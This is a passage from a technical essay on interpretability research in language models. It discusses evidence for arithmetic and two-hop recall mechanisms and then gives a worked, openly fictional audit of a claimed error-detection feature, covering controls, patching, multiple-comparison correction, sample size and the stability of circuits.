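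Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the second account better. On 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group detected that the numbers ended in 6 and 9, so the sum had to end in 5. Together these point to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

The best evidence for the last-digit step comes from a different kind of text, a journal citation, in which adding the volume number to the year before the journal began gives the year of publication. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active there. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the rule implies. The swap changed only the digit that the step should control, which supports a claim about content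 and part of a claim about mechanism. The experiment doesn't test how the model combines the last digit with the estimate of size.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A feature for "ends in 6" is active at every tenth number, which is one position on a circle with ten places, so many such features together could approximate a rotation. Removing the neurons for one combination of digits could help distinguish the accounts. The resulting errors should be concentrated in sums with those digits if the model relies on separate heuristics, and more widespread if the neurons all contribute to one rotation. For now, the evidence supports mechanisms for parts of addition, but there is no agreed mechanism for the whole.

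### Two-hop recall: from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's 2025 account of the Dallas question started with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the method, which begins with building a *replacement model* that uses a transcoder instead of the original model's MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million features across all layers.

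On each prompt, they add the reconstruction error back and copy the attention patterns from the original model. They then compute how strongly each feature affects the others, remove the weak connections, and group related features by hand.

These steps limit what a graph can explain. The error has no interpretation, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why the model moves information about Texas to the position where it predicts the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that an effect that passes through several features in the replacement model may not exist in the original. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and rely on interventions in the original model for evidence.

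Besides the swap from Texas to California, suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. So each of the two inputs to the proposed rule separately affects the part of the answer it should control. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the rule applies less neatly outside the original category.

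This is strong evidence about content and some evidence for a mechanism on that prompt. It is weaker evidence about two-step questions in general, because the example was one of the successes and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The patches in *Layer-Order Inversion* measure only a fall in the correct answer's probability, so they are evidence only of influence.

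*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, improves on the Dallas study by testing many questions with randomly chosen swaps. Its method finds one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. It does this by estimating how a small change in an activation affects the model's chance of saying that word, immediately or later, and averaging over 1,000 prompts. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the activation's coordinates along the two words' directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

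The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions spiders. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The directions come from general text and weren't trained to make these swaps succeed, so the objection about flexible mappings is much weaker here than against a mapping fitted to the same questions.

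However, the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, 8. The researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which is good evidence that the model uses the concept of the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

They also applied the same swap to different questions, which a test of content should do. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures could mean that the model sometimes reaches its answer by other routes, or that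 the directions are poor estimates of its concepts.

These results support claims about the content of the model's representations across a range of questions, and add evidence about the order of steps. They don't explain how the model gets from "ant" to 6. The researchers also made the swaps at every token position, so the results don't show at which position the step happens.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* also tests combined interventions on 40 of its questions about flags and capitals. Changing both the country and its capital produced the target answer more often than changing the country alone. If the country fully determined the capital inside the model, the second change should have added nothing. Either the country swap was incomplete, or information about the original capital reached the answer by another route. A more informative test would make the two changes conflict, such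 as by setting the country to Greece and the capital to Paris. If the model works through the steps in order, it should then answer a question about the capital's airport as if the capital were Paris.

The Anthropic paper also follows a calculation with two unspoken intermediate results. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, "21" became the top-ranked word first, then "42" about 8% of the model's depth later, and "49" only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that each result affected the output at about the depth where it appeared. This identifies the quantities and their order for one calculation, but still not how the model adds 4 and 17 or doubles 21. The calculation is also much simpler than the problems people use reasoning models for. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes this gap between idealised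 experiments and real-world reasoning as a fundamental challenge for the field.

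## A worked audit of one reasoning-feature claim

Suppose a researcher ranks the 65,536 features of an SAE by how much more active they are on chains of thought than on ordinary text. Feature A ranks near the top and is active where the model revisits a sum it got wrong. The researcher claims that *this feature signals that the model has noticed an error in its previous step*. The claim, features and numbers are fictional, but several published claims about error detection are similar.

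Suppose feature A has also passed the checks on the autoencoder, including the random baselines. It could still be a word detector. Some of the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found are for single words or groups of close synonyms, so a feature for "wait" could reappear with every seed.

### Predictions before data

"Noticed" needs a testable definition, because a model's text may not show whether it noticed an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and let the models continue. The models carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected it in writing in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 45.3%.

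It is unclear whether the model notices the error in these silent recoveries. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a hidden ability to detect errors. The model might instead solve the problem again from the question. Phan and colleagues hid the question and still saw recoveries, but a chain of thought often restates enough of the question for the model to solve it again.

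The researcher therefore uses only errors that the model corrects in writing in at least eight of ten continuations, and writes down three predictions.

| Level | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is more active after an error, with or without a cue word | The error raises activation by less than 1.0, or by less than the cue word does |
| Influence | Suppressing the feature makes the model correct fewer errors | Suppressing matched random features does as much |
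| Content | Copying the feature's value to a correct step makes the model name that step as the mistake | Copying random features does so as often |

The threshold of 1.0 is a fifth of the feature's usual activation when the model corrects itself. Setting it now prevents the researcher from later picking one that the data happen to pass.

### Separating the error from the cue word

The researcher writes 200 sets of four texts. Within a set, the texts differ only in whether the sum is wrong and whether "Wait" follows it. The table shows one example set and, for each of the four kinds of text, feature A's highest activation after the sum, averaged over all 200 sets.

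| | Cue word | No cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "17 + 25 = 32. Wait, so the total is" (5.0) | "17 + 25 = 32. So the total is" (1.1) |
| No error | "17 + 25 = 42. Wait, so the total is" (4.8) | "17 + 25 = 42. So the total is" (1.0) |

Each effect is the average of two differences:

$$\text{cue effect} = \frac{(5.0 - 1.1) + (4.8 - 1.0)}{2} = 3.85$$

$$\text{error effect} = \frac{(5.0 - 4.8) + (1.1 - 1.0)}{2} = 0.15$$

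The claim fails because the cue word raises the activation about 26 times as much as the error does, and the error effect is far below 1.0. The model usually corrects these errors, so the researcher can't explain the small effect by saying the model overlooked them.

The researcher would have missed this by comparing ordinary texts. Self-corrections usually contain both an error and a cue word, while most other steps contain neither, so they would have seen a difference of $5.0 - 1.0 = 4.0$ and attributed all of it to the error. Token injection would have shown that "wait" activates the feature, but not whether errors do too.

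The error effect might still be statistically significant. If it varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.0, its standard error is $1.0/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The effect would probably be real, but much too small to support the claim.

Phan and colleagues' "critique vector" could have the same problem. They averaged the activations over final answers in which the model had recovered from an inserted error, then subtracted the average for ordinary runs. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the tokens this vector promotes most include "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually". They treat these tokens as support for their interpretation, but a direction for hesitant wording would promote much the same tokens. Steering with the vector did improve error detection, which is evidence that the vector influences the model's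 behavior. Comparing answers with matched wording would help show whether it also tracks errors.

The misleading cue can also be a match between two numbers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four small models that could often recognise a wrong solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Certain attention heads compared the digits of the two results. When both results were the same wrong number, one model's accuracy fell to 12.39%, although all four models could work out 5 + 8 correctly. Without tests on these consistent errors, the heads would have seemed to detect wrong arithmetic rather than mismatched numbers.

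### A feature that passes

Feature B, from the same SAE, gives different results:

| | Cue word | No cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| No error | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Feature B's error effect is 3.1 and its cue effect is 0.4, so it passes the correlation test. But wrong sums are also unusual text, and feature B might respond to anything unusual. The researcher therefore adds correct but unusual sums, such as "17 + 25 = 40 + 2". Feature B averages 1.3 on these, which counts against that explanation.

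The researcher can now test feature B by patching. Each of 200 new texts contains three correct steps and a question about which step has a mistake, with 0 for none. The unpatched model answers 0. Each text is paired with a matched text that has an error in one step, say step 2. The researcher copies feature B's value from just after that step into the same position in the correct text, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. The researcher predicts that the patched model will answer 2.

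| Intervention | Model names step 2 |
|---|---|
| Copy feature B's value after step 2 | 70% |
| Copy matched random features after step 2 | 3% |
| Copy feature B's value after step 3 | 4% |

In the last row, the model usually names step 3 instead. Feature B might still just draw attention to a step, so the researcher repeats the patch with a different question, "Which step has the largest total?" The answer changes in only 5% of texts, which supports the narrower interpretation.

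The researcher also patches in the other direction, giving feature B its error-free value in texts with a real error. This lowers the share of texts in which the model names the right step from 90% to 62%. The model evidently has other ways to find the error, so the result needs the interaction check that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose.

Many signals that predict errors may play no causal role in them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe gave a random wrong solution a higher error score than a random correct one about 95% of the time. Removing the probe's direction while two models generated text changed their accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

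Their patching results only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. Blending in activations from a correct solution cut one model's accuracy to zero, which suggests that the patch damaged the model but doesn't show that the model ignores the signal. In another model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the patching accuracies reported for that model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain from five solved to seven.

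### Searching thousands of features

If none of the 65,536 features responded to errors, about 3,277 would still pass a test at $p < 0.05$ by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper reproduces the effect in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, where some activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

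The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives $0.05/65{,}536 \approx 0.0000008$, which suits a claim about one feature. For a list of candidates, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, aiming to keep the expected share of false discoveries in the list below 5%. Reporting 50 features would require the 50th-smallest p-value to be below $0.05 \times 50/65{,}536 \approx 0.00004$.

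Neither correction would have saved the researcher from feature A, whose response to "wait" is far too large to be chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't fix the exaggerated size of the largest measured effect. With a standard error of 0.07, the largest measured effect among 65,536 features with no real error effect would be about 0.3. That feature's expected effect on new texts would be zero. The researcher should therefore choose features on one dataset and measure their effects on another. The second test needs correction only for the features chosen in the first, so 20 candidates would need a threshold of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$.

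The new texts should differ in more than their numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues generated their problems from eight sentence templates. For each template, they used 5,000 prompt pairs to find a circuit and another 1,000 to choose its size. They then combined the circuits and tested the combined circuit on the same eight templates. The results are good evidence about how the circuit works on those templates, but a harder test would use new sentences and new kinds of error.

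Random controls need similar care. They should be active about as often as feature B, and patching them should change the activation by about as much. The same applies to positions, which should come from comparable places in other steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value for comparisons with randomised models that also works here:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

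If none of 99 matched features reaches feature B's 70%, then $p = 1/100$. With only 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. These p-values are valid only if the researcher chose feature B using other data, since the best of thousands of features would probably beat 99 random ones by luck.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the same paper, classifiers trained on each layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from classifiers trained on 100 randomly weighted copies of the model.

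### How many texts are enough

For a flip-to-target rate $r$ measured on $n$ independent texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.064$$

So feature B's rate is 70%, give or take about 6 points. With 20 texts the margin would be 20 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. Comparing two rates takes more data than measuring one. If another feature had a rate of 60% on a separate 200 texts, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of 9.

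These margins are too narrow if the texts resemble one another. Suppose the 200 texts come from 20 templates with ten sets of numbers each, and results within a template correlate at 0.3. The sample then provides only as much information as $200/(1 + 9 \times 0.3) \approx 54$ independent texts, and the margin is 12 points. The researcher would learn more from 100 templates with two sets of numbers each.

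A comparison that looks precise can also be unreliable if the sample is small. Yuan and colleagues report that activations after the first written step capture 98% of the full solution's predictive performance (0.787 versus 0.800). But the test had 89 problems, and the 95% interval for the 0.787 score runs from 0.634 to 0.840. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) sets a better example on sample size. It tests whether an error-detection signal affects the model's verdict on 1,000 trivia questions in Gemma 3 27B, and repeats the experiment in a second model.

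### How much findings vary

A margin of error accounts only for which texts were sampled from one source. The result may also change with the wording, the SAE's random seed or the analysis settings.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuits. They first patched individual connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. When they estimated effects with a fast approximation that researchers often use instead of patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

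They then searched for circuits in three models using 100 resampled versions of each dataset. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 would score $72/128 \approx 0.56$, which was also the average overlap they found. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average overlap of 0.80.

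Changing the settings could matter even more. In one model, on a year-completion task, two searches with different settings found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet their outputs differed from the full model's at similar rates, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Some of this instability involves circuits that explain the model poorly. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the same model's circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Such poor circuits can be expected to differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers use at least 100 resamples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.

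Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect of wording. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A better scoring method made circuits more stable under resampling but didn't remove the differences between templates. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each sentence, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over datasets and didn't reword this task.

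Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every possible wording. That claim goes further than their evidence from small models and simple tasks, and circuits with different connections can still work in the same way. But their point about wording applies to Feature B. Its 70% could be an average of 95% on written equations and 45% on sums described in words, so the researcher should report the rate for each template.

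Paulo and Belrose found that an SAE's features also vary with its random seed. If SAEs trained with other seeds have a feature that matches feature B, the researcher should repeat the patches with those features and report the range of flip rates.

### What the researcher can write

The results for feature B support a claim about content on these prompts, but not yet the original claim about what happens when the model reasons. The researcher tested inserted errors and asked the model directly about mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' study, silent recovery was common after inserted errors but occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs. The researcher still needs to suppress feature B while the model works through problems normally and check whether it corrects fewer of its own errors.

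| Level of claim | Least evidence that supports it | Control most often missing | Wording the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | An effect of the expected size on new texts, after correcting for the search | Texts with the cue word but no error | "Feature B is more active after these arithmetic errors than after correct steps, with or without a cue word." |
| Influence | A larger change in output than from matched random features, at values the feature normally takes | Random features that are active as often and change the activation as much | "Changing feature B changes how often the model reports a mistake on these prompts." |
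| Content | A high flip-to-target rate on new templates, with its margin of error and the rates for random features and positions | The same patch with a different question | "On these prompts, feature B carries information that a step is wrong, and the model's answer uses it." |
| Mechanism | The predicted result from changing each step, alone and in combination, on new templates | A test for which a rival explanation predicts a different result | "On these prompts, one route to a correction runs from the wrong sum through feature B to a re-check." |
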